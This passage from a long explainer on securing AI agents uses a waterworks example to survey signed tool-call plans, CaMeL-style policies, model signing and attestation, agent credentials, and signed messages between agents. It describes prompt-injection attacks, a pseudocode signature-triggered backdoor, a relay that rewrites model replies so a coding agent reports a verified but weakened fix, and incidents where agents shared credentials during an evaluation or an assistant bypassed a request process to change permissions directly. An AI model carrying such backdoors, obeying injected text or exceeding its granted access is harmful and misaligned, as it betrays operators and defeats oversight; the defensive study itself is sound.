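One signature covers the whole list, because changing any step would change the hash in the step before it. Code releases one step at a time and accepts a tool call only if it fits the current step. An email containing the instruction "open valve 3" can't get that valve opened at any step. The agent can still choose values within the limits. If it reads reports to decide how far to open valve 2, a false report could make it choose 30% when 10% would have been right. Weng and colleagues report that attacks on this system almost never succeeded on AgentDojo and several other tests.

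### What the signature proves

Rajagopalan and Rao make strong claims for their design. The companion paper says that its guarantees hold mathematically, however skilled the attacker, and that breaking them would require breaking the cryptography. This is true of some of the questions the waterworks would ask about a command to open valve 2:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Did a registered agent send this command? | The signature |
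| Has anyone changed the valve number or the policy ID? | The signature |
| Is it a recording of an earlier command? | The sequence number |
| May this agent open valve 2? | The policy, if its author wrote the right rule |
| Should valve 2 be open now? | The policy, if its author foresaw the situation |
| Does the command serve the user's request? | A model's comparison with the original text, which is only advisory |

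A prompt injection changes what the model proposes, and the agent's software signs the proposal as usual, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature. In an example from Rajagopalan and Rao, a poisoned document makes a model request a file of passwords. The request has a valid signature, but the tool refuses it because a policy forbids files with "credential" in their names. Of the 11 attack patterns they tested, they list ten, including prompt injection, as blocked by policy. Cryptography rules out the other, session fixation, in which an attacker tricks someone into using a session that the attacker already controls.

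Their proofs about policies are also limited in scope. They show that combining policies never permits something that one of them forbids, which follows from the way the code combines them. The proofs assume that the checking code runs correctly, that nobody can bypass it, and that the registry of keys and the store of policies are trustworthy. They can't show that the policies forbid the right things, and a missing policy adds no restrictions.

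The companion paper unintentionally provides an example. It describes an agent that tries to read a file called "cred.txt" and states that a ban on names matching "\*credential\*" blocks the attempt. Under the usual meaning of the asterisks, the ban covers only names that contain "credential" in full, so it would miss this file even though every signature would be valid and the proof would still hold.

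Both papers report that the system stopped every attack in their tests without blocking anything legitimate. In *Authenticated Workflows*, the tests comprised 174 cases, made by repeating 18 attack variants across different software and settings. The authors designed both the system and the tests, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the companion paper builds on. The results are good evidence that the code enforces the policies it has, but weak evidence that a customer would write adequate ones. The companion paper also identifies policy writing ("garbage in, garbage out") as the biggest limitation.

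Weng and colleagues' list has the same limit. Its signature proves that the supervisor approved step 2 as written. If step 2 had read only "open a valve", an injected email could have determined which valve was opened.

### Who will write the rules?

The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison wrote that he had trouble with such rules himself, even with two decades of experience in application security. If the rules are too strict, the system keeps asking for permission and users start approving everything. He hoped for well-chosen default rules and a clear interface. Rajagopalan and Rao let a company write general rules once, and its departments and teams can add to them. The two found that common rules, such as denying access to passwords, worked well in their tests.

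CaMeL's policies can't express some rules, because each policy checks one tool call at a time. The waterworks might require the agent to close every valve it opens, but a policy that checks the call to open a valve can't check whether a later step closes it. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program before running any of it. It converts the program into a diagram of every path it could take and uses a standard verification program to search for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner gets a description of the path and tries to repair the program.

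In a test based on a company's security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. It can't replace the checks made during the run, because the other six policies depend on facts that aren't available beforehand.

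CaMeLoT can also use a language model to draft rules from the user's request. The model fills in a fixed set of forms, and ordinary code turns them into rules and rejects any that name a nonexistent tool. This saves the user some work, but if the model misreads the request, it can still produce a valid rule that doesn't match what the user wanted.

### Is the protection worth the lost tasks?

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the benchmark without CaMeL, so adding multi-CaMeL lowered its score on ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points for no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and that participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested. Nasr and colleagues had already found that tests of trained defences had the same weakness of relying on fixed attacks. CaMeL's restrictions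 don't depend on recognizing the attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that stronger models lose less performance, and describe the loss for the strongest ones as modest. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and GPT-4.1 lost 33. Claude Fable 5 lost about 20, so the trend isn't perfectly regular. Even 8 points may be too much for an assistant that books restaurants. The waterworks could reasonably accept a larger loss to avoid an irreversible flood, because a person can finish a task that the agent abandons.

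Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. The extreme case is a request such as "do the jobs on the list that Julia emailed me". The steps are in the email, so a planner that can't read the email can't write the program. Microsoft's Fides system calls its planner again after each action but still hides what the tools return. In the computer-use tests, Fides completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Weng and colleagues intend their system for work in which staff can approve the steps in advance, and they exclude agents that choose steps and tools as they go.

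Foerster and colleagues reply that fewer tasks depend on untrusted data than appear to, because a good planner can predict most of what it will find. Where it can't, the designer can limit what the email can trigger to a fixed list of jobs. The planner writes a branch for each job that Julia might ask for, and the quarantined model picks one based on the email. Anyone who can send such an email can then make the agent do any job on the list, so every job on it has to be safe no matter who sends the email. The waterworks could include "report the level in tank 2" and leave out "open valve 3".

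## 2025 and 2026: what a signed model or an agent's credential proves

The rules that control access to the valves apply to a particular agent, and the signature on a tool call proves that the command came from a holder of that agent's key, but it doesn't establish what counts as the agent. Lampson and colleagues could let a digest of a program's code stand for a role because the code determined what the program would do. The waterworks' agent, however, combines weights, a system message, tools and the server that runs them, and it often acts for a member of staff. The waterworks could identify the agent by a hash of the weights, an attestation from the server, a credential issued to the running agent, or a record of the person who delegated the task, each of which proves something different.

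### Signing the weights

A model usually reaches its users as a folder of large files, often from a public download site. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, a software industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing such folders. It works like this:

1. The publisher's copy of the tool hashes every file in the folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens.
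2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. It can use a long-term key, or log in to an existing account and get a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. If it uses a temporary key, a public transparency log records the signature.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

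```
manifest  = settings:   H(settings)
            tokenizer:  H(tokenizer)
            weights 1:  H(weights 1)
            weights 2:  H(weights 2)
signature = Sign(publisher's key, manifest)
```

The user has to specify which signer to expect. Otherwise an intruder could alter the weights, sign a new manifest with their own account and pass the check.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the files since the publisher signed them. It doesn't help if an intruder had already got into the publisher's computers, as happened with SolarWinds. Reproducible builds would expose that kind of attack in ordinary software, but they are hard to apply to models. Few publishers release all their training data, retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, and parallel arithmetic on accelerators can produce slightly different weights each time.

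### Same hash, different behaviour

A file's hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The waterworks might quantize the model, which means storing each weight less precisely, to fit it on a cheaper accelerator. If the stored values go up in steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.40. The new file has a different hash even if the model gives almost the same answers as before. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also changes the hash. In both cases the publisher's signature no longer matches, so whoever made the change has to sign the new file, and users have to trust that signer too.

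Many changes to an agent's behaviour don't involve the weights at all:

| Change | Hash of the weights file | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Save the same weights in another file format | Changes | Stays the same |
| Quantize the weights | Changes | Usually changes slightly |
| Fine-tune the model | Changes | May change a little or a lot |
| Rewrite the system message | Stays the same | May change a lot |
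| Add a tool that opens valves | Stays the same | May change a lot |
| Send the agent an email with an injected command | Stays the same | May change for that task |

An agent that summarizes inspection reports and one that floods a street could have identical weights. The waterworks can add the system message and the list of tools to the manifest, so that a change to either is detectable, but it can't add the emails that the agent will read later.

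A hash identifies a program or model file but doesn't describe its behaviour. A programmer who has the code matching an ordinary program's hash can read it and work out what the program does when it receives "open valve 3". Nobody can yet do this reliably with the weights of a large model, so people know its behaviour mainly from testing.

### Attesting to a property

Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble described a similar problem with ordinary computers in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004). A TPM's report is a form of binary attestation, because it identifies the exact programs that a machine loaded. The owner of the server that receives the report usually cares more about how the machine behaves, such as whether it keeps one customer's data separate from another's. With binary attestation, the server needs an up-to-date list of hashes for every acceptable version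 of every program. The server's owner can also use the report to exclude a competitor's operating system, however secure that system is.

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a machine should instead prove that it has the property the server needs. The server could then accept an update without learning its hash, as long as the update kept the property. Somebody still has to establish that a program has the property, and they described three ways to do it. An expert or a tool can analyse the code, trusted software can enforce the property while the program runs, or a third party can examine the program and sign a certificate for it. Such a certificate still depends on a hash to identify the program the third party examined.

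The waterworks might want its agent never to open valve 3 because of an email. Analysing the weights can't currently establish that it never will. A third party could test the agent and certify the results, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers broke defences that had passed tests by their own developers, who weren't trying to hide anything.

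### A backdoor with its own signature check

A dishonest developer could do much worse. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, for example to approve or refuse loans. The company secretly adds a signature check to the model:

```
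split the input into m and s
if Verify(public key, m, s):  give the opposite answer
otherwise:                    give the ordinary answer
```

Here m is the main part of the input and s is a signature hidden in its least significant digits. The company has the private key, so it can reverse the decision on any loan application by making unnoticeably small changes to a few digits. The model authenticates commands from the company that secretly controls it, much as the pump authenticates the controller.

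A tester who only submits inputs and reads the answers would have to find a valid signature to see any difference from an honest model. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, no feasible amount of testing will find one. This result applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the tester can't look inside the model, where they might spot the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for some simple training methods. One of them, random Fourier features, picks part of the model at random and trains the rest. A dishonest trainer can pick that part from a doctored distribution that contains a backdoor. A tester with all the weights and the training data then has no efficient way to tell the model from an honest one, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. (The problem, continuous learning with errors, is related to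 the lattice problems behind some newer encryption.)

The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has put one in a published model. The stronger result doesn't cover large language models, and it doesn't rule out every defence, since an owner may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. For example, adding random noise to a loan application could destroy a signature in its last digits. The equivalent for an email is less clear. Still, the theorem means that an evaluator can honestly certify only that testing found no backdoor, not that none exists.

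The waterworks is more likely to succeed with enforcement, because it can attest to the code outside the model. If programmers have reviewed the code that checks each command, that code's hash is useful evidence that no command to open valve 3 leaves the machine. This holds whatever the model's weights contain, provided commands have no other way out.

### What a weight hash is good for

A hash can still tie a deployed model to the one that somebody evaluated. If an evaluator publishes its test results with the hash of the weights it tested, the waterworks can compare that hash with the hash of the file it is about to load. If they match, the supplier hasn't substituted a cheaper model, and nobody has fine-tuned the model since the test to remove its refusals.

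The evaluation may be imperfect, but it applies to the right model. Hashes also help if researchers later find a backdoor in a particular set of weights. Every owner can check for the affected file, and loaders can block it, as Secure Boot blocks programs on its forbidden list.

This works only if the evaluator tests what the customer will run. If the evaluator tested the full-precision weights and the waterworks has a quantized copy, the hashes won't match, and the waterworks will know not to assume that the results carry over. But if the evaluator tested the same weights as a chatbot with no tools and the waterworks connects the model to valves, the hashes will match despite the difference. The evaluator could make that difference visible by publishing a manifest of the whole configuration it tested, including the system message and the tools.

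### Which model produced this output?

The waterworks can check a hash when it loads the model on its own server, but an auditor or a customer who uses a model over the network can't. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who is legally required to run a particular audited model. The operator's software keeps a signed record of what the agent did, who authorized each action and what the outcome was. But the same software writes every entry, so it could record the audited model's name while running another model. The signature proves only that a holder of the operator's key made the record, not what was running at the time.

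Sokolov's remedy is to attest to the model along with the rest of the machine. The server measures the model into a TPM register, next to the measurements of its start-up code. After an action, the TPM signs those registers together with a hash of the recorded outcome and a nonce from the auditor:

```
quote = Sign(TPM key, registers || H(outcome) || nonce)
```

Sokolov tried this with a TPM emulated in software:

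| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected model measurement and a new nonce | The check passed |
| Different model measurement | The signature was valid, but the registers didn't match |
| Old quote with a new nonce | The check rejected the quote as out of date |
| Forged outcome with a genuine quote | The check failed |

Sokolov cares most about the case where the model measurement differs. The operator's record can show a properly authorized action while the TPM's report contradicts the operator's claim about the model. An auditor therefore needs to check separately whether someone authorized the action and whether the machine was in the state the operator claimed.

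The experiment shows that the protocol can work but little more, because it used no real TPM or agent and a made-up value stood in for the model's hash. Even a real TPM would sign whatever outcome the software gave it. The quote is therefore evidence that the model produced the outcome only if the software between the model and the TPM reports the model's outcome accurately, so the auditor has to check that software's measurements too.

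Sokolov grants that attestation moves trust to the hardware vendor and whoever checks the reports. The TEE.fail attacks make that trust hard to justify for some hardware. Some operators also haven't done the engineering work needed to measure the model, and NVIDIA's reports don't identify the AI model on the chip.

The auditor can't confirm an answer just by rerunning the model, either, because most models choose their words partly at random. To get the same output, the auditor would need the random number generator's state and hardware that does the arithmetic in the same order. Attestation describes the machine, but researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that a particular model computed a particular output.

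### Ana asks for valve 2

Thousands of agents may run on copies of the same weights, so a hash of the weights can't distinguish the waterworks' agent from a stranger's. Each running agent therefore needs its own credential. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, found that identity methods designed for people fit agents badly, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. An agent has no fixed location, may exist for only a few seconds, and is easy to copy in large numbers.

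An agent may also act for a person. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition, distinguishes agents that run without a user from those that carry a user's identity and intent. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax says an agent that does a job for the whole business should have its own identity, with only the permissions that job requires. An agent that does a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do and the logs show both names.

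Suppose an engineer called Ana asks the agent to open valve 2 by up to 30%. With current standards, the request could go like this:

1. *The agent gets an identity.* The agent starts with no password or key. It contacts a local service that follows SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. The service asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer with a registered description, which can include a hash of the program's files. If they match, the agent gets a certificate for the name "valve-agent" that typically expires within hours.
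2. *Ana delegates the task.* Ana signs in and confirms the exact request. The agent presents evidence of her sign-in and its own certificate to an authorization server. The server issues a token under OAuth, the standard that also lets people give an app access to their online calendar without telling it their password.
3. *The agent proves that the token is its own.* It sends the token to the pump station with a fresh signature from its private key. The method is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP).
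4. *The pump station decides.* It checks the server's signature on the token, the agent's signature on the request, the expiry time and the permission. It then logs that valve-agent opened valve 2 for Ana.

The token might contain:

```
on behalf of:  ana
acting:        valve-agent
audience:      pump station
permission:    open valve 2, at most 30%
expires:       10:05
key:           H(agent's public key)
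```

The audience field prevents the pump station, or an intruder who controls it, from using the token at the chemical store. The permission field uses an extension called Rich Authorization Requests. Older OAuth tokens often carry a broad label instead, such as "valves", which would let the agent open any valve. Listing Ana and the agent separately lets the pump station distinguish a command Ana sent herself from one an agent sent for her, which is the purpose "Accounting for bwl" served in the logic of Lampson and colleagues.

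The key field matters because an ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who has a copy. Agents leave many copies, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards body NIST, notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. With DPoP, a thief also needs the agent's private key, because the agent must sign the token's hash, the time, a unique number, and the type and address of the web request.

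But the signature doesn't cover the body of the request. If the valve number is in the body, only the encrypted connection protects it from tampering, so a compromised relay where that connection ends could change valve 2 to valve 3. The pump station would catch this change because the token permits only valve 2, but it would not catch a change from 10% to 30%.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be an isolated security evaluation. According to the Kantara report, they found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. Credentials tied to a cryptographic key would have been harder to share, but the agents also exploited software flaws and might have got in anyway.

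Ana's confirmation needs protection too. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, points out that the record of a confirmation is meaningless if the agent can click its own "approve" button. For risky requests, it proposes requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical passkey. It also proposes that the receiving system accept each confirmed request only once. If the reply to "run the pump for ten minutes" got lost and the agent tried again, the waterworks would return the original result instead of running the pump again.

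The delegation gets harder to follow when valve-agent passes part of the task to another agent. A July draft at the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, describes how to combine SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards for agents. Its design uses the original user's details in each authorization decision and records them for audits. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it doesn't yet carry the authority of a standard.

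### A valid token and a bad decision

If every check succeeds, the checks provide good evidence that the registered program is running, that Ana delegated this task, and that the agent may open valve 2. As with the signed tool calls, they provide no evidence that valve 2 should be open now. Even if a false level report misled the agent, the token is valid and the log accurately records that the agent acted for Ana.

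Thakker makes the same point about proxies, which attach a credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. A proxy stops the agent from leaking the credential, but not from misusing it. Thakker calls a proxy that adds a credential to any request the agent makes "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He wants each proxy to have a list of permitted destinations and each agent behind it to have its own identity. He sells technology services, but his argument doesn't depend on any product.

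An agent can also overstep without an attacker. The *Biometric Update* opinion piece describes a test of an office assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to documents and dashboards. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. The change would have looked legitimate in the log if the assistant had been using an administrator's account. The system would have refused the change if the assistant's token had permitted only filing requests.

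Kantara warns of a slower problem called identity drift, in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and authorization stays the same. If the waterworks replaces the model behind valve-agent with a stronger one, the agent may keep its name and all its permissions. Including the model's hash in the registered description would help, because the new model would get no certificate until someone approved it. This resembles DICE, in which new firmware gives a device a new identity. The waterworks would still miss a new system message or tool unless it registered those as well.

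### NIST's questions and tenets

NIST took up these problems in 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agents inside companies, initially excluding agents from untrusted outside sources. Much of the paper consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware. It also asks how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

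The centre got around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, said that people disagreed on whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and that more favoured extensions. NIST decided to cover consumers' agents as well as companies'.

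The August post applied long-standing advice to how people were using agents. Many users were giving agents the users' own passwords, which makes it impossible to tell who did what. Others were issuing keys that never expired, or running agents on their own computers with full access to their accounts. NIST recommended giving each agent its own identity, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it, with short-lived and narrowly limited tokens. Like Willison, it warned against asking people to approve too many actions.

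On October 27, 2026, NIST published ten design principles in a post by Booth et al., *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Each agent should be accountable under its own identity and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter.

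The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Code determines what is allowed, and it always gives the same answer for the same request and policy. CaMeL and the signed tool calls take this approach, and NIST, a government agency, now includes it in general guidance. To stop a confused deputy, the tenets combine it with delegation and least privilege, which would limit the damage if the model misused valve 2.

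NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Its August post had already identified several areas where the work was incomplete:

| Area | State of the work in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumers' agents | The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, was in the early phases of work on credentials that tie an agent to its user |
| Chains of agents | Specifications such as Transaction Tokens were still exploring how to reduce authority each time one agent delegates to another |
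| Where agents run | Specialists had not yet agreed on standard ways to deploy them |
| Human approval | There might be no standard for balancing security against the number of requests people can handle |

Consumers' agents may be the hardest of these. Companies control both sides, but a shop or bank doesn't control a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell it from the customer if the customer has shared a password. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, mentions the centre's September plan to demonstrate agent identity in a software development environment. NIST intends to finish the project with a practice guide containing example systems and how its laboratory built them.

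## 2025 and 2026: signed messages between AI agents

A credential can identify the agent making a request to a shop or a pump station, but the request may depend on messages from other agents, merchants or the company that runs the model. Someone who changes one of those messages can change what the agent asks for without touching its credential. Under current protocols, only some of these messages are signed.

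### What the protocols sign

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange messages. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an agent card, which its owner can sign. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves or the results agents send with them. Encryption protects a message only as far as the next intermediary, which can change it before passing it on.

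Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) signs more. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, describe three signed records, called mandates, for each purchase:

| Mandate | Signer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user | What the user wants, such as a certain running shoe in a certain size |
| Cart | The merchant | The products and prices in the order |
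| Payment | The user's wallet | Permission to charge a particular card for that cart |

Anyone involved in the purchase can use these mandates to check that the right parties authorized it and that nobody has altered it since. The mandates don't record why the agent picked one product over another.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rewriting the Response Path* that remote model providers send replies to agents without a verifiable integrity tag. If a reply contains a tool call, the agent runs it.

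### A relay that rewrites the model's reply

Many developers send their model traffic through a relay, a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers. A relay may be cheaper than a direct connection, or available in a country where the provider isn't. Luo and colleagues looked at 25 popular agents and chat programs for which a relay would make sense, and found that 23 let the user set one up.

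The relay has to read a request to route it to the right model, so the agent's encrypted connection ends at the relay. The relay can therefore also read and change the model's reply.

Suppose the model's reply contains a call to open valve 2 by 10%, and the relay changes the figure to 30% before the reply reaches the waterworks' agent. The agent's software then signs the altered call, so the pump station receives a validly signed command that Ana's token permits.

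Luo and colleagues built such a relay and tested it on coding agents. In one case, a model had correctly repaired part of Django, a widely used web framework. The relay replaced one function in the repair so that web pages would no longer neutralize malicious scripts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applied the altered repair and, after the tests passed, reported a verified fix.

They repeated this kind of attack on 12 Django problems with five models. The resulting code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% when the relay changed nothing. It passed the ordinary tests in 51.7% of cases, compared with 58.1% without the relay's changes, so developers would have had little sign of trouble. On a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the weakness the relay had introduced.

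Defences that look for suspicious content rarely caught these changes, because the altered code looked like normal code. The attack also succeeded in 50.1% of tests against CaMeL, because the relay could insert a line into the planner's program before it reached CaMeL's interpreter, which trusts that program.

The provider can expose such changes by signing the reply before the relay gets it. A signature over the whole reply would cause false alarms, because honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing. The scheme that Luo and colleagues propose, sign-c, therefore puts the parts that determine the agent's actions into a standard form and signs only those:

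```
actions   = each tool call and its arguments, in order; why the model stopped
signature = Sign(provider's key, session || turn || H(request) || H(actions))
```

A small program next to the agent recalculates the hashes and passes the reply on only if they match. If the relay changes a value in the actions from 10% to 30%, H(actions) no longer matches. The session and turn numbers stop the relay from replaying an old reply, and the request's hash stops it from substituting the model's answer to a different request.

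The relay could also remove the signature, which would work if the agent accepted unsigned replies. To prevent this, the program keeps a record of which connections should carry signatures and rejects unsigned replies on them. It has to get that record and the provider's public key by a route the relay doesn't control, either directly from the provider or in the program's signed installation file. The relay can still block all messages, but the user would notice.

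In tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply, and in one benchmark it accepted all 694 genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to replies that typically took almost 18 seconds. But Luo and colleagues ran the signing software themselves, and users won't get this protection until providers offer it. The signature also doesn't cover the model's ordinary text, so a relay could still rewrite the explanation that a person reads before approving a tool call.

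### Signing the user's requirements

The user's request can also change as it passes between agents. An orchestrator writes instructions for several workers, and a merger combines their proposals into a decision. At each step, a model may drop a requirement by mistake, or an attacker may alter one. Chen and colleagues tested how much a signature helps.

Suppose a supervisor at the waterworks writes that valves 2 and 3 must not exceed 60% in total. One worker sets valve 2 and another sets valve 3, so neither can make sure on its own that the decision follows the rule. In Chen and colleagues' design, the orchestrator turns each requirement into an exact quotation and a condition that code can test:

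```
quote:      "Valves 2 and 3 must not exceed 60% in total."
condition:  valve 2 + valve 3 ≤ 60
signature = Sign(orchestrator's key, all items || task ID || nonce)
```

The list of items is called a manifest. The system uses it as follows:

1. Code discards any item whose quotation isn't in the original request or whose condition isn't valid.
2. Code signs the manifest with a key that no model can see.
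3. Before the workers start, code checks the signature and stops the task if it is wrong.
4. Code tests the merger's decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If it fails again, the system refuses to act.

(The experiments used a MAC with a single key. Chen and colleagues later rechecked all 832 stored manifests with a separate signing key for each orchestrator and got the same results.)

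They wrote 48 tasks about computer access, payments and suppliers, each with three settings and two requirements. They ran every task with six ways of passing on the requirements and under five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their main measure was the unsafe commit, a decision that the system carries out even though it breaks one of the user's requirements. The rates for three of the six methods were:

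| Condition | Structured text (JSON), no check | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay shortens the message | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay alters a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| A tool gives a worker a false "revision" | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A tool tells the merger that a requirement is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

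Across the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured text to 9.0% with signed manifests. Unsigned manifests averaged about 35%, so more than half of the fall came from having code check the final decision, and the rest came from signing. The signature made a difference only when the relay altered a requirement. In that case, the code tested the decision against the attacker's version of the rule if the manifest was unsigned, but detected every alteration if it was signed. Because a signature guarantees this detection, Chen and colleagues treat the result as a check on their set-up rather than a discovery.

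The system also became safer mainly by refusing to act. With no attack, structured text and signed manifests both led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, but the system with signed manifests refused to act in 39.6%. When the relay altered a requirement, the system with signed manifests refused in 97.9% of runs and completed none correctly. An attacker could therefore stop the waterworks from operating its valves by altering every manifest, much as an intruder in a car could use bad tags to trigger a strict limit on failed checks.

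Chen and colleagues also compared the code with a language model given the same manifest and decision. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The code missed some because the manifest was wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct manifest, unsafe commits fell to zero under every condition.

Two other open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, made fewer mistakes to begin with, breaking a requirement in 2.8% and 8.3% of runs with structured text and no attack. Signed manifests raised those rates to 11.1% and 16.7%, because the orchestrator sometimes wrote a condition incorrectly and the code then enforced it. The manifests helped these models almost entirely by protecting against the relay, where unsafe commits fell from 83.3% and 100% to zero.

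### One line before the signature

Chen and colleagues then attacked the orchestrator before it wrote the manifest. They added one line to the end of the request, as might happen if a user forwarded an email along with their instructions. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The table shows unsafe commits with signed manifests, and how often a set of additional checks refused harmless requests:

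| Model | No attack | Line added before signing | Harmless requests refused by the additional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Every unsafe commit in this test came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it. The rule about exact quotations didn't prevent this, because the attacker's line was in the text the orchestrator received and could be quoted exactly. At the waterworks, the merger would receive a correctly signed list that omitted the 60% limit.

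The additional checks run between writing the manifest and signing it. In one check, code searches the request for words such as "must" and "never" and blocks signing if no manifest item covers a sentence containing one. Applied to the recorded runs, the checks blocked all 76 unsafe commits that the added line had caused. They also blocked 22 harmless requests for Qwen3-8B. Without the checks, only four of these would have ended correctly, while seven would have led to an unsafe commit and 11 would have produced no decision.

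Chen and colleagues note that this is a best case, because they took some of the checks' word lists from the same templates as the attacks. The checks wouldn't detect an attacker who quoted the supervisor's sentence exactly but got the orchestrator to write 90 in the condition instead of 60. Nobody has tested the checks against an attacker who adapts, the kind that defeated most of the defences Nasr and colleagues examined.

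For irreversible actions, Chen and colleagues also suggest showing the manifest to the user before signing it. They didn't test this, but the supervisor could easily compare "valve 2 + valve 3 ≤ 60" with the original sentence. A requirement such as "avoid disturbing the residents" would be harder to compare because no simple formula captures it.

The study is a preprint, its tasks are synthetic, and its main results come from models with at most about 20 billion weights. The only commercial model, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6-luna, was tested on 12 tasks. The added line raised that model's rate of unsafe commits with signed manifests from 8.3% to 75.0%. A larger model might write better manifests and be affected by the added line less often, but the signature would still protect whatever the model wrote, correct or not.

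### A false fact and a valid cart

AP2 has a similar gap between what the user wants and what the parties sign. Louck and colleagues tested what a dishonest merchant could achieve by changing only the text of its product listings. They used AP2's published sample system without modifying it, and ran it on the line of small Gemini models that its sample agents use by default:

| Attack | What the merchant's text makes the agent do | Success rate |
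|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Fetch another customer's payment methods | 90% |
| Altered cart | Add an item, raise a price or redirect the payment | 56% |
| False fact | Choose a more expensive product from the listing | 73.3% |

These rates are for a persistent attacker. The researchers improved the wording of the credential and cart attacks over three rounds, from initial success rates of 32% and 14% respectively. They tested the false-fact attack on a newer model than the one used for the other two attacks. On the older model, it succeeded 23.3% of the time.

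A model can learn to ignore the commands in the credential and cart attacks, but the false-fact attack contains no commands. Suppose the waterworks asks an agent to buy a pump seal, and a merchant lists one for $40 and another for $65. The merchant falsely adds that the manufacturer has discontinued the $40 seal and replaced it with the $65 one. Because of this claim, the agent orders the $65 seal. The merchant signs a cart that contains a real product at its listed price, and the wallet signs the payment. All the signatures are valid, so a check of the signed records finds nothing wrong.

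Louck and colleagues designed a defence, A-VIP, that handles each attack separately:

- For the credential lookup, the agent no longer supplies a customer's email address. The system identifies the customer from the login session and issues a single-use token that works only for that cart and merchant.
- For the altered cart, code compares the cart with a saved copy of the listing. It rejects extra items, changed prices, totals that don't add up and payments to a different merchant.
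- For the false fact, code asks the user to confirm if they set no budget and the agent chose something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product.

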